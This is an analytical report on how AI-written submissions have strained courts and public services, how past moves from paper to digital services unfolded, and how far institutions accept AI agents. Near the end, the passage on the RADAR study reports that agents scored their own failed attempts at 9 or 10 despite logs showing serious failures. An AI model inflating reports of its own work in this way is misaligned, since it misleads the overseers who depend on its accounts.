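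A new company cannot exist until its directors pass the identity check. For an existing company, the check has been a duty enforced by a later penalty, and one of the unverified directors delivered accounts to Companies House before anyone prosecuted her. Requiring the check first stops an agent that has no principal, while a later penalty deters only someone whom a court can find and fine.

Companies House also plans to verify the people who file documents, whether or not they are directors. It has delayed this change twice, to November 2027 at the earliest, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026). For now, a director's agent can send routine filings without the registrar knowing anything about who prepared them. The new rule would require a verified person behind each filing as well as behind the company, though that person could still have software fill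 in the forms.

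## What happened when AI made applications and complaints cheap to write

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have asked a chatbot to write a complaint, an objection or a lawsuit and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues looked for public services strained by this practice. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the definition covers surges in requests that people write with a chatbot and submit themselves.

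### How researchers found 84 surges

Schmitz and colleagues scanned 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and tax, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services to investigate and then gathered evidence on them, and a human reviewer decided which to include. Each case had to meet three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make requests cheaper, for example by writing a complaint that anyone can submit online.
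- Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in 20 candidates met all three criteria, mostly because nobody had publicly blamed AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outsiders, such as news outlets, blamed it in the other 26. Nineteen cases involved courts and legal services, more than any other area.

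In 87% of the cases, AI had its effect by making text easy to write, and a person still handled the website and the attachments. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites by themselves. Officials might not notice if they did, because a short online form looks the same whoever fills it in, while a long objection in a chatbot's style is easy to spot.

A surge can be quantitative (more requests) or qualitative (longer or more complicated requests). Schmitz and colleagues classed 50 cases (60%) as quantitative and 76 (90%) as qualitative. These counts include 42 cases that were both, leaving 8 that were only quantitative and 34 that were only qualitative. In German social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

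This method can't show that AI caused the surges. The researchers included only cases in which someone blamed AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues reply that if AI weren't the cause, many separate institutions would have to have made the same mistake. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but officials who read the same news about AI don't reach their conclusions fully independently. The dataset may also miss many real cases, since an agency has to notice AI's part in a surge and say so publicly.

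### Self-represented litigants in American federal courts

American federal courts provide better evidence because they record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were about 23,200 such cases a year on average before 2023, and 41,490 in 2025.

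The rise has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 filings by May 2026. If that count follows the fiscal year, which starts in October, filings were running ahead of the 2025 pace.

Filing a federal case normally costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. The number of self-represented cases nearly doubled despite this fee. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new suits came from people who would not otherwise have sued.

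The extra cases also brought more work. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Shah and Levy found that these cases took about as long as before, though Schmitz and colleagues cite the research as evidence that they have become longer.

### Could something else explain the American rise?

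Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much of it to AI. It points out that filings began to rise in 2021, that household debt was growing, and that federal agencies cut back their enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves.

The early start is a weak objection because filings with and without lawyers both recovered after the pandemic, and the self-represented share stayed flat. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

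Debt does not explain the increase well either. People who fall behind on their debts get sued, so hardship should produce more defendants without lawyers. But Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while those with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from 19,705 to 39,167.

Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the larger rise in 2025, but it cannot explain the rise in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change of administration.

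A comparison with prisoners rules out some other causes. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 federal districts. A change in a court's fees or in the way it recorded cases should have affected both groups. By 2025, the self-represented share outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share among prisoners, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. Roughly a fifth of the 6.6 points came from a fall among prisoners. The comparison also can't rule out weaker enforcement, which would mainly affect people outside prison. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks.

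Differences between types of case suggest more specifically that easier writing played a part. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases, where the plaintiff usually has to write a detailed complaint. The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases, and it fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Small claims filings in California did not rise. The claim is a one-page form, so a chatbot saves little writing, and the plaintiff still has to attend the hearing.

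Attempts to detect AI text in the complaints suggest that AI played a role, but how large a role is uncertain. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not include legal text, and that such tools often miss paraphrased text.

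Cohen-Sasson used a different measure, writing style, and estimated that 13.9% of freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the false-positive rate. That study covers the two categories of case where self-representation rose most. Across all civil cases, self-represented filings rose by 55%, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later filings. The comparison is rough, but detected AI writing accounts for less than half of the increase. Either the detectors miss many users, including those who take a chatbot's advice and write in their own words, or something besides AI also drew people into court. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused all of it.

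The increase in complaints has not clearly led to more justice. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints won no more often. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said that self-represented litigants still very rarely win. Georgetown Law interprets Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, noting that these litigants now lose somewhat less often and settle slightly more often. A settlement can be worth a lot to someone who would previously have given up.

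### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over matters such as unemployment benefits and health insurance. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Increases across whole regions were much smaller. The regional appeal court, Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026), reports rises of 15.6% in Berlin and about 9% in Brandenburg. New suits rose by 9.3% in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

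North Rhine-Westphalia had a bigger surge before chatbots. Suits there rose 15% to a peak of 89,384 in 2018. In 2025 there were 66,308, about a quarter fewer. The welfare association VdK (2026) attributes the national waves of 2018 and 2019 to billing disputes between health insurers and hospitals. The backlog in North Rhine-Westphalia also grew in 2025 partly because courts closed fewer cases, for the sixth year running. If they had closed as many as in 2024, it would have grown by about 300 cases instead of nearly 3,500. Longer submissions may have slowed the judges, but the decline in closed cases started well before ChatGPT.

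The strongest growth in 2026 has been in urgent proceedings, which people use when they can't wait for an ordinary judgment. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites figures from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support. From January to July, urgent cases rose by 125% on the year before, ordinary suits by 19% and objections filed with the jobcentres themselves by 31%. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). In September, ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) linked AI to a doubling of urgent cases at a social court in northern Germany.

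The groups Sell cites offer another explanation, that jobcentres have become much harsher. This would explain the difference between urgent cases and ordinary suits better than easier writing does, since a chatbot can draft either, although it might also steer people towards urgent cases. Both explanations could be true, because a harsh decision gives someone a reason to sue and a chatbot makes suing easier. ntv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (2026) names AI as only one of several reasons for the rise in Bavaria.

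Many of the claims are justified. About a third of the suits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. Mistakes or omissions by officials explained 51% of the successful objections. Sozialgericht Detmold, a court in North Rhine-Westphalia, reports that claimants' success rate across all suits fell from 37.1% to 33.8% in 2025. This would be consistent with easier applications attracting weaker claims, but a fall of three points at one court could have other causes.

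### Information requests and public comments

A freedom-of-information request asks a public body to release documents it holds. A chatbot can write one in seconds, but officials then have to find the documents, decide what to withhold and reply. Schmitz and colleagues, relying on a report in *The Guardian*, write that the Australian government considered bringing back fees for such requests and cited a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. The government's claim is weaker evidence than the American court records, because a government may have other reasons to want fewer requests.

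Claims about floods of public comments also need checking. RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood* describes how supporters of a go-kart track that risked losing its lease used AI to help send a council 3,682 submissions. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words, but at 250 words a minute that would take 23 hours. The submissions averaged only about 94 words, which most people can write without help, so the operator's appeal on social media may have mattered more than the AI. The council would need extra time to assess the comments, but it can answer them together when thousands make the same point. German and Japanese authorities have already dismissed consultation responses in batches.

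### Which services are most exposed

The more serious cases in the dataset include German social court suits, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to Dutch property valuations, which affect how much tax owners pay. Schmitz and colleagues find that submissions in these cases have large consequences, either because the claimant can gain money or because the law obliges officials to work on them. They also find that these services had few formal limits on the number or length of submissions, so the difficulty of writing a good one had kept demand down.

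People can also win money through a California small claim, but the hearing and the cap on larger claims still limit how many they file, even when AI does the writing. Schmitz and colleagues list tax returns among the services most at risk, but note that the limit of one return per person a year restricts how much demand agents can add. The extra returns would have to come mainly from people whose refunds are too small to justify the effort of filing today.

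A surge in applications can strain budgets even when officials can handle the paperwork. The British government bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a surge of valid claims could cost more than planned. Schmitz and colleagues combine such factors in a risk matrix, but they have not yet tested whether it predicts which services will struggle.

Organisations with many similar claims may add more filings than individuals do. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies already use AI to file debt-collection suits in American state courts, and many win because the defendant never responds. One company can create work for thousands of defendants as well as for the court.

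### How institutions have responded

Governments explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases, often with mild measures such as guidance on using AI. The table shows the more substantial responses.

| Response | Cases | Example | What usually slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| More friction | 14 (17%) | Japanese officials blocked some consultation responses by internet address | Sometimes a narrow change in the law |
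| Small redesigns | 13 (15%) | South Korea introduced a way to check case numbers in civil litigation | Building and connecting software |
| AI tools for staff | 21 (25%) | British planners use AI to analyse the sentiment of comments | Legal limits on automated decisions |

None of the 13 redesigns was a broad reform. Replacing free text with structured forms, or paying a benefit without an application, requires several agencies to agree on data and often requires new legislation, which can take years. An agency can charge a fee with little more than a payment system, and it can require appointments if it has a booking system. Caps are also quick to introduce, as NIH's limit on applications per researcher showed. An overwhelmed agency will therefore tend to add friction, even if redesign would serve everyone better.

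Fees and appointments are hardest for people who are poor, ill or far from an office. An online identity check can block people without the right documents, and a cap mostly affects frequent applicants, including those with several good claims. When an online channel closes, people who struggle with forms also lose the help AI could have given them.

Germany may soon face this choice. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* reported in November that urgent cases in social courts had risen by 47% and that there were plans to charge a fee. If a fee deterred ordinary suits against jobcentres regardless of their merit, about one in three of the suits never filed would have at least partly corrected a decision. Some of the people deterred would be unable to afford the fee because a jobcentre had wrongly stopped their money.

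Fees and caps also leave much of the problem unsolved. In the 34 cases where submissions became more complicated but not more numerous, limiting their number would not reduce the main burden. A court that charged for a 4,000-page letter would still have to read it. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, notes that judges must examine AI-written arguments carefully even when they are partly irrelevant or false. It proposes an online service that helps people file social court cases, which could produce clearer claims without turning anyone away. The president of North Rhine-Westphalia's regional social court has asked for simple applications and more dialogue, according to ntv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026).

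Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to contain most surges, as it has in the past, though they did not measure how well any of the recorded responses worked. They also warn that some kinds of friction will weaken as agents improve. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block software, no longer work reliably. Fees, caps tied to a verified identity, and appointments should remain effective for longer, because an agent cannot get past them by writing better text.

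The brake on agents has therefore already weakened where it came from the effort of writing. Someone who would once have given up on writing a 20-page complaint can now file one this evening, without an agent that can use the court's website. She may still wait a long time for a judgment, since an ordinary suit at the Detmold court took an average of 19.4 months in 2025. If the court responds to the surge by requiring a fee or an appointment, she has to pay or attend once, while a company with 500 claims would have to do so 500 times. The new requirement could therefore restore much of the limit on volume that writing used to provide.

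## How long earlier moves from paper to digital services took

An agency that can't cope with AI-written requests can start charging a fee within months, but removing a requirement has usually taken much longer. American tax preparers sent the first electronic returns in 1986, but the share of individual returns filed electronically didn't reach 90% until about 2020. Estonia, known for its digital services, didn't let couples apply for a divorce online until December 2024. However, some governments dropped in-person requirements within days in March 2020.

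The table compares ten cases and shows whether any mandate applied to the public or to the institution. "Not established" means there is no reliable official or scholarly figure for that date.

| Case | First working system | Legal mandate | Half of transactions | Nine-tenths | Last compulsory paper or in-person step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US individual tax returns | 1986 | 2011–12, on paid preparers | 2005 | About 2020 | Paper signature form until 2002; some amended returns still need paper |
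| Estonian income tax returns | 2000 | None on individuals by 2008 | Between 2001 and 2007 | 2009 or 2010 | Not established |
| Estonian divorce applications | December 2024 | None | 2025 | Not established | One meeting with an official remains |
| Aadhaar identity numbers, India | 2010 | 2017, on people filing tax returns | 2014 (share of residents enrolled) | Not established | Enrolment in person remains |
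| UPI payments, India | 2016 | None on the public | 2020–21 (share of digital retail payments) | Not established | Not established |
| German public services | Varies by service | 2017, on authorities, with a deadline of 2022 | Not established | Not established | Varies by service |
| GOV.UK Verify | 2014 | None | Never | Never | Closed in 2023 |
| UK open banking | 2018 | 2017, on the nine largest banks | Not established | Not established | No paper, but the customer must approve access |
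| US health-record APIs | Not established | 2020, on software developers, with a deadline of 2022 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Remote notarisation, US | 2012, in Virginia | None | Not established | Not established | Varies by state |

### American tax returns

In the IRS's pilot of electronic filing, five tax preparers in three cities filed 25,000 returns, according to the agency's history of the program (IRS, 2011). A preparer phoned a service centre in Cincinnati, where an employee plugged the phone into a modem with a tape drive and then carried the tape to another computer. The system accepted only returns that were due a refund. It went nationwide in 1990, when preparers filed 4.2 million returns, and from 1992 it also accepted returns from people who owed tax.

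The IRS needed only one pilot season to get tax returns sent electronically, but taxpayers still had to mail a signature form. It began testing replacements for the form in 1999. The process became paperless in 2002, 16 years after the pilot, when the IRS let everyone sign with a personal identification number.

In 1998, when about a fifth of U.S. tax returns were filed electronically, Congress set a goal of 80% by 2007. The *Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998* called paperless filing the "preferred and most convenient" method, but Congress also barred the IRS from requiring individuals to use it. The electronic share of individual returns passed half in 2005. In 2007, it was 57.5% for individual returns and about 48% for all major types of return, according to the IRS Oversight Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (2008).

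Congress then required tax preparers to file individual returns electronically if they filed at least 100 a year from 2011, or at least 11 from 2012. The *Annual Report to Congress* (2013) of the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, which advises the IRS, shows the effect. The electronic share of all major returns rose by 8 percentage points in 2011, less than 3 in 2012 and a projected 2 in 2013. The electronic share of individual returns reached 80.4% in 2012, five years behind target.

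Electronic filing took until about 2020 to reach nine-tenths of individual US tax returns. The IRS's *Returns Filed, Taxes Collected, and Refunds Issued* puts the share at 89.1% in the 2019 fiscal year. The IRS's *Calendar Year Projections of Individual Returns by Major Processing Categories* (2021) gives 93.4% for the 2020 calendar year, or 149.5 million of 160.1 million returns. The share has hardly changed since, reaching 93.7% in fiscal 2025, according to *Returns Filed, Taxes Collected, and Refunds Issued*.

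The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) imply a higher electronic share, 97.9% of returns received by 24 April this year, but people who file on paper tend to file late. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) notes that more than 1.4 million further paper returns arrived in the two weeks after 18 April 2025, so only full-year figures are comparable.

*The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* reports that a paper return costs the IRS 43 times as much to process as an electronic one. In the 2025 season, the 6% of returns filed on paper took 72% of the processing budget for individual returns. Amending a return can still require paper, *Money* reported in 2026, and in early May the IRS was working through amended returns it had received in February.

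Other kinds of return moved later. In 2012, 27.7% of employment tax returns, which employers file for their payrolls, were electronic. The projected share for 2015 was 33.3%, compared with 86.3% for individual returns, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Employment returns had a later start, as the IRS opened electronic filing to the main quarterly employment form only in 2003. Nine years after that, their electronic share was higher than that of tax returns in 1998, 12 years after the pilot. Because forms at the same agency went digital many years apart, a single date for the change would be misleading.

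### Estonia

Estonia has about 1.3 million people, and its digital services depend on two shared systems. The first is a compulsory identity card with a chip and two codes. The holder enters one code to log in and the other to give a binding signature. The second is X-Road, which lets the databases of public bodies and private companies exchange information securely.

*Estonian e-Government Ecosystem* (Vassil, 2015) uses system logs to trace how people took up Estonia's digital services. Parliament passed the laws on identity documents and digital signatures in 2000, and the state issued the first cards in January 2002. For almost five years people hardly used the cards electronically, and use grew quickly only from late 2007. In the early 2000s, fewer than a third of Estonians had ever been online. X-Road, the state's data exchange system, began with about 10 institutions and 40 services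 in 2003. It had nearly 900 institutions by 2014 and more than 1,600 services by 2015.

Online tax filing in Estonia spread faster than the card. It began in 2000 with 3% of people, according to *Why tax declaration is a favourite sport for Estonians*, by the country's investment promotion agency, Invest Estonia. *E-Tax Board was used for more income tax returns than ever* (Tere, 2008) reported that the share passed 88% in 2008, and The Independent's *Nearly all Estonia's taxpayers file returns via net* put it at 92% two years later. Estonia therefore took about 10 years from launch to reach nine-tenths, compared with 34 years in the United States.

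By spring 2008 most Estonian taxpayers were filing online, although the identity card had only just begun to catch on. Many of them probably logged in through their bank, since public services also accepted bank logins. The banks wanted customers to stop using branches and paper code cards, so they handed out identity cards, promoted them, and joined two telecom companies in paying for a project that taught more than 100,000 people to use computers. The tax authority also encouraged online filing by refunding online filers in under a month, while everyone else typically waited three to six months.

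Vassil argues that queries rose sharply once X-Road connected about 50 databases, and logins once it connected about 75. This is plausible, because a login is more useful when more services accept it. But internet access and computer skills also rose as databases were added, so the graphs can't show that reaching these thresholds caused the growth.

X-Road also removes some friction that AI agents can't. Estonian law forbids public bodies from asking for information that another connected database already holds. A parent who applies for parental benefit doesn't have to prove the child's birth or her earlier salary, because the system fetches the records. If she has lost a document she would otherwise need, this helps her more than any assistant that fills in forms.

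The last services moved online very late. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed *Perekonnaseisutoimingute seaduse muutmise seadus* (2022) in October 2022. The amendment let couples apply to marry without appearing in person from that December, and to divorce from December 2024, almost 23 years after the first identity card. Applying for divorce had meant about 20 minutes of paperwork with an official, according to The Baltic Times' *Application for divorce can now be filed electronically in Estonia* (2024). When DW reported on the new service in 2025, about 60% of divorces since its launch had started online.

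Estonia announced that all its public services were digital, but a divorcing couple must still meet an official, who formally ends the marriage. According to Delano's *With online divorce, Estonia's government services go 100% digital*, the move to online divorce cut the number of meetings from two to one. An AI agent could prepare the application, but both spouses would still have to sign it and attend the meeting.

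### India

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that India ties to a resident's fingerprints and iris scans. The government issued the first one in September 2010 and the billionth in 2016. Parliament passed a law to govern the scheme only in March 2016, when most residents already had a number. From July 2017, the government required the number on tax returns. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld that requirement but stopped banks and phone companies from requiring Aadhaar. People still enrol in person, because a machine has to scan their fingers and eyes.

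The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets an app made by one company move money between accounts at different banks. A bank-owned company launched it in 2016, and within five years it carried more than half of India's digital retail payments by number. That total excludes cash, so UPI's share is higher than it would be if calculated like the American and Estonian tax figures, which include everyone who still used paper.

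UPI had help from a crisis that the Indian government created in November 2016, months after the launch, when it cancelled the notes that made up most of the country's cash by value. Smartphones and mobile data were also getting cheaper, and the government later barred fees on most UPI payments to shops. These changes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. UPI was also a new service, so nobody had to replace an old form or repeal a signature rule to introduce it.

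### Germany

Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 gave federal, state and local authorities until the end of 2022 to offer their services online. The authorities sorted these services into 575 groups. Most were not available nationwide by the deadline, and a 2024 amendment set no new general deadline.

German municipalities handle much of this work themselves, from registering cars to issuing permits, and they use different software. Under a scheme called "one for all", one state could build a service for the rest, but thousands of authorities each still had to adopt it and connect it to their own systems. The Act also concentrated on the applicant's side, so an authority could put a form online and still have staff print the submissions.

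Identity and signatures also caused problems. German identity cards have had an online function since 2010, but for years few people used it, partly because so few services accepted it. Many laws still required a handwritten signature, so legislators had to change them or accept an electronic substitute. Five years was too short a deadline for all of this, and the Act set no penalty for missing it.

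### GOV.UK Verify

GOV.UK Verify was Britain's attempt to give its public services a shared identity check without an identity card. Users chose a company, such as Experian or the Post Office, which checked their documents and credit history and gave them a login. Ministers approved the strategy in 2011 and the platform in 2013, and public trials began in October 2014. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) covers what happened next.

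| Measure | Forecast | Result by early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Sign-ups that succeed at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

A government review in 2017 found that Verify's technology worked to specification, but people and departments had little reason to use it. At least 11 of the 19 services that used Verify also let people sign in online another way. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, was Verify's biggest customer. About 70% of its claimants tried to sign up, and only 38% of those succeeded. The rest needed checks by hand, which added to the work that Verify was meant to save departments.

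The contracts made this worse. The government paid the companies for each new user and expected the price to fall as numbers grew, but numbers stayed low and the average price stayed above £20. The tax authority was the only department to pay its invoices from 2016–17 to 2018–19. By September 2018 the programme and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million, or about £43 for each person who had signed up by the following February.

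More than 20 reviews examined Verify, the UK government's online identity service, and in July 2018 one of them recommended closing it as quickly as practicable. The Cabinet Office announced that public funding would stop in March 2020, but Universal Credit depended on the service, and the government extended it when claims jumped in the pandemic. Verify closed in 2023 and was replaced by GOV.UK One Login. Most people could avoid using Verify, but company directors could not avoid their identity check, and around 90% of live companies complied with it within a year.

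### When outside software got access

A website can serve millions of people without giving other companies' programs a way to use the service. Open banking in Britain and health-record APIs in the United States are useful comparisons because regulators ordered institutions to give outside software access.

Britain's competition authority concluded in 2016 that the large banks faced too little competition. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest to build standard APIs, through which other companies' apps could read accounts and start payments with the customer's permission. The system opened in January 2018, although some banks needed more time. It took about two years to reach a million users and more than six to reach 10 million.

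Before an app can connect to a customer's bank account, the financial regulator has to approve the company behind it, and the customer has to approve access through her bank. At first, she also had to log in again with the bank every 90 days to keep the app connected. Many people let connections lapse, so in 2022, four years after the system launched, the regulator allowed customers to renew their consent in the app instead.

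By the mid-2010s, most American hospitals had moved to electronic records with the help of large federal subsidies, but patients often could not get their data into an app of their choice. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act called for APIs that made records available "without special effort". The detailed rule came out in 2020 and gave developers of certified record systems until the end of 2022, six years after the Act, to supply a standard API.

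Epic, one of the largest vendors, urged hospitals to oppose the draft rule, arguing that apps could misuse patients' data. The worry was reasonable, since American health privacy law often doesn't cover apps patients choose themselves. Epic also stood to lose some control over who could build software that used its records.

### What the pandemic removed in weeks

For centuries, anyone signing a property deed before a notary had to be in the same room. Virginia allowed notarisation by video from 2012, and other states followed slowly. New York's governor permitted it by emergency order on 19 March 2020, with immediate effect. The order lapsed in June 2021, and the state's permanent system of electronic notarisation began in January 2023, almost three years after the order was issued.

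American employers had to inspect new workers' identity documents in person until March 2020, when a waiver let many do so over video. After the waiver ended in July 2023, the government replaced it with a permanent remote option for employers who also check each worker against a federal database called E-Verify. Other employers must still inspect the documents in person.

Other waivers ended completely. A law passed in September 2020 and backdated to that January let witnesses in England and Wales watch the signing of a will by video. It expired in January 2024. A will takes effect only after the person who made it has died, so a court can't ask her whether someone off camera was pressuring her. A notarised loan document raises fewer such worries because the signer is usually alive to object.

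These cases show that the law can change very quickly when the alternative is to stop a service altogether and the replacement already exists. Everyone involved already had video calls, but no emergency order could have set up an identity card system like Estonia's in New York by April.

### Why some moves were fast and others slow

Mandates worked best on organisations that were able to comply. American tax preparers already had the software when Congress told them to use it, and nine British banks could each hire engineers. Germany, by contrast, imposed its mandate on thousands of authorities that depended on one another. The American goal of 80% electronic filing bound only the IRS, which was banned from making anyone file that way. The IRS Oversight Board (2007) asked Congress to lift the ban, provided the IRS first did all it reasonably could to attract voluntary electronic filers. More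 than half of individual returns were electronic before any mandate on preparers, so the mandate sped up a move that was already well under way.

A shared identity system seems to matter most for spreading digital services from one agency to hundreds. The IRS got most taxpayers online with its own signature number, but Estonia needed something broader. *Government as a Platform* (Margetts and Naumann, 2017) describes Estonia's registries, data exchange and secure identification as layers on which agencies could build services. The University of Konstanz's *Prof. Dr. Ines Mergel* page summarises work by Kattel and Mergel that also stresses compulsory electronic identity, along with close networks between officials and companies. An identity system achieves little on its own. With Verify, users wanted more services before they signed up, and departments wanted more users before they connected.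 Estonia solved this problem by making its identity card compulsory and having banks accept it.

Savings for the institution are a weaker cause of faster adoption than they first appear. The IRS had a strong financial reason to get rid of paper, but still took about 34 years to get nine-tenths of returns filed electronically. It couldn't collect the savings until millions of other people changed their habits, and some preparers suspected that electronic filing was a plot to gather information for audits. Faster refunds gave taxpayers their own reason to switch. Verify's savings were mostly projections in its business case, and the estimate fell by three-quarters when the expected users didn't sign up.

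A federal system slows a change when states or towns run the procedure. This slowed Germany, and it is why notarisation went digital state by state in America. India is federal too, but national bodies ran both Aadhaar and UPI and did not need each state to build its own version.

Signature laws can keep one step of a process on paper long after the other steps are ready to go digital, as happened to American taxpayers until 2002. But changing the law doesn't by itself get people to sign digitally. Estonia recognised digital signatures in 2000, but people didn't make them in large numbers until years later.

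Incumbents helped or resisted the move to digital services depending on what they stood to gain. The tax firms H&R Block and Jackson Hewitt gave electronic filing what the IRS calls a tremendous boost, and Estonian banks did the same for the identity card. Both groups kept their customers and cut some costs. British banks opened their accounts to competitors only when ordered to. American tax software companies helped to get rid of paper but defended another source of friction, the need to go through them to file. In 2003 they agreed to offer free filing to most taxpayers, and the IRS promised not to build a competing service. The IRS dropped the promise in 2019 and ran its own free filing site in 2024 and 2025, before the government discontinued it.

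### How far the comparison can be trusted

Ten cases can't separate the effects of six causes, especially when several causes appear together. The sample is also lopsided. Estonia, UPI and American tax filing are in the table because they succeeded and published their numbers, and Verify is there because auditors investigated it. Many other projects were abandoned before launch and left no dates, so the typical attempt probably went worse than the table suggests. The cases that have not reached nine-tenths also have no finishing date, so an average of the finished ones would underestimate how long the moves take.

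Estonia is an especially risky model. Government Transformation's *Stop citing Estonia* argues that enthusiasts recommend its system without allowing for the country's small size or the compulsory identity card the system relies on. The Resolution Foundation's *Estonia's radical transformation* (2024) also found that the country's digital agenda seemed to have lost its early momentum.

The bigger problem with applying these dates to AI agents is that most of them record when people switched from paper to screens. An Estonian taxpayer can approve her return on a website in five minutes, but that is little evidence of whether a program of her choice may send it for her. The American system is unusual because it accepted files from preparers' computers from the start. Software companies and preparers still send the returns, using identification numbers that the IRS issues to authorised firms.

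Even there, software mostly sends data to the IRS and retrieves little from it. ETAAC's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) recommends that the IRS build more secure APIs and let authenticated third parties retrieve its wage and income records about a taxpayer on demand. Forty years after the pilot, tax software can submit a finished return in seconds, but taxpayers may still have to find the figures for it themselves.

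## How to tell whether institutions are opening to AI agents now

An institution can accept submissions from software, as the IRS does, and still be closed to it in other ways. News that a service has gone online or added a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do there. Looking for four levels of access is more useful.

### Four levels of access

| Level | What an agent can do | How to check | Examples in December 2026 |
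|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable information | Read the rules, fees and forms | Ask an agent for the fee and a link to the official page | America.gov, the US government's new chatbot |
| 2. Structured data | Look up records in a fixed format | Find the documented API and see what it returns | Companies House's free company data |
| 3. Online transactions for a logged-in person | Help its user, who has to log in and confirm | See whether she can finish without paper or a visit | First American passports for some adults |
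| 4. Transactions under recognised delegation | Finish the task itself, within limits its user sets | See whether the institution can tell the agent from the user and accepts what it does | Mastercard's pilot purchases by agents |

One institution can be at several levels at once. For example, a service can let people apply online without offering any structured data. Recognised delegation makes the biggest difference for agents, because the institution then knows that it is dealing with an agent and knows who authorised it and for what. When an agent borrows its user's login instead, the institution attributes every click to the user and may close the account if it discovers the agent.

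Meow's business accounts are partly at this level, since the bank gives an agent its own key but the owner approves each payment. British open banking also partly qualifies, for apps from companies the regulator has approved. Public services have mostly allowed delegation only to registered professionals such as accountants.

### How far agents get with public services

Agents can't yet reliably reach even the right page. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) asked four AI models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. They then had agents look for one service, usually a birth certificate, and go as far as the login screen. On 10-point scales, the models' explanations scored an average of 2.37 points higher than the agents' attempts to reach the service, and they scored higher in every country.

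The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little by itself. The explanations earned points for citing official sources, and nobody checked whether they were accurate. The differences between countries are more informative. The gap was 5.12 points in Saudi Arabia and South Africa but 0.92 in Estonia, and it was almost unrelated to national income. Jordan and colleagues attribute the gap to how governments build their websites, including faults that can be fixed without passing a law, for example pages that stay blank until a script runs, addresses that change, or filters that reject all software.

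These results may already be too pessimistic. The agents ran in spring 2026 on models that are now old, and a newer model would probably get through more of the confusing menus, though not through a filter. But the agents rated their own attempts, and in early trials they gave themselves 9s and 10s even when their logs recorded serious failures. The researchers then started requiring evidence for each score and had a second model audit the logs.

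Structured data is much rarer than readable pages. In *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, Vota (2026) reports that interfaces built for software scored zero in 84% of observations, each pairing one country with one model. The remaining 16% may overstate what a citizen's agent can use, because a country could earn credit for a system like Estonia's X-Road, which an individual parent's agent can't connect to.

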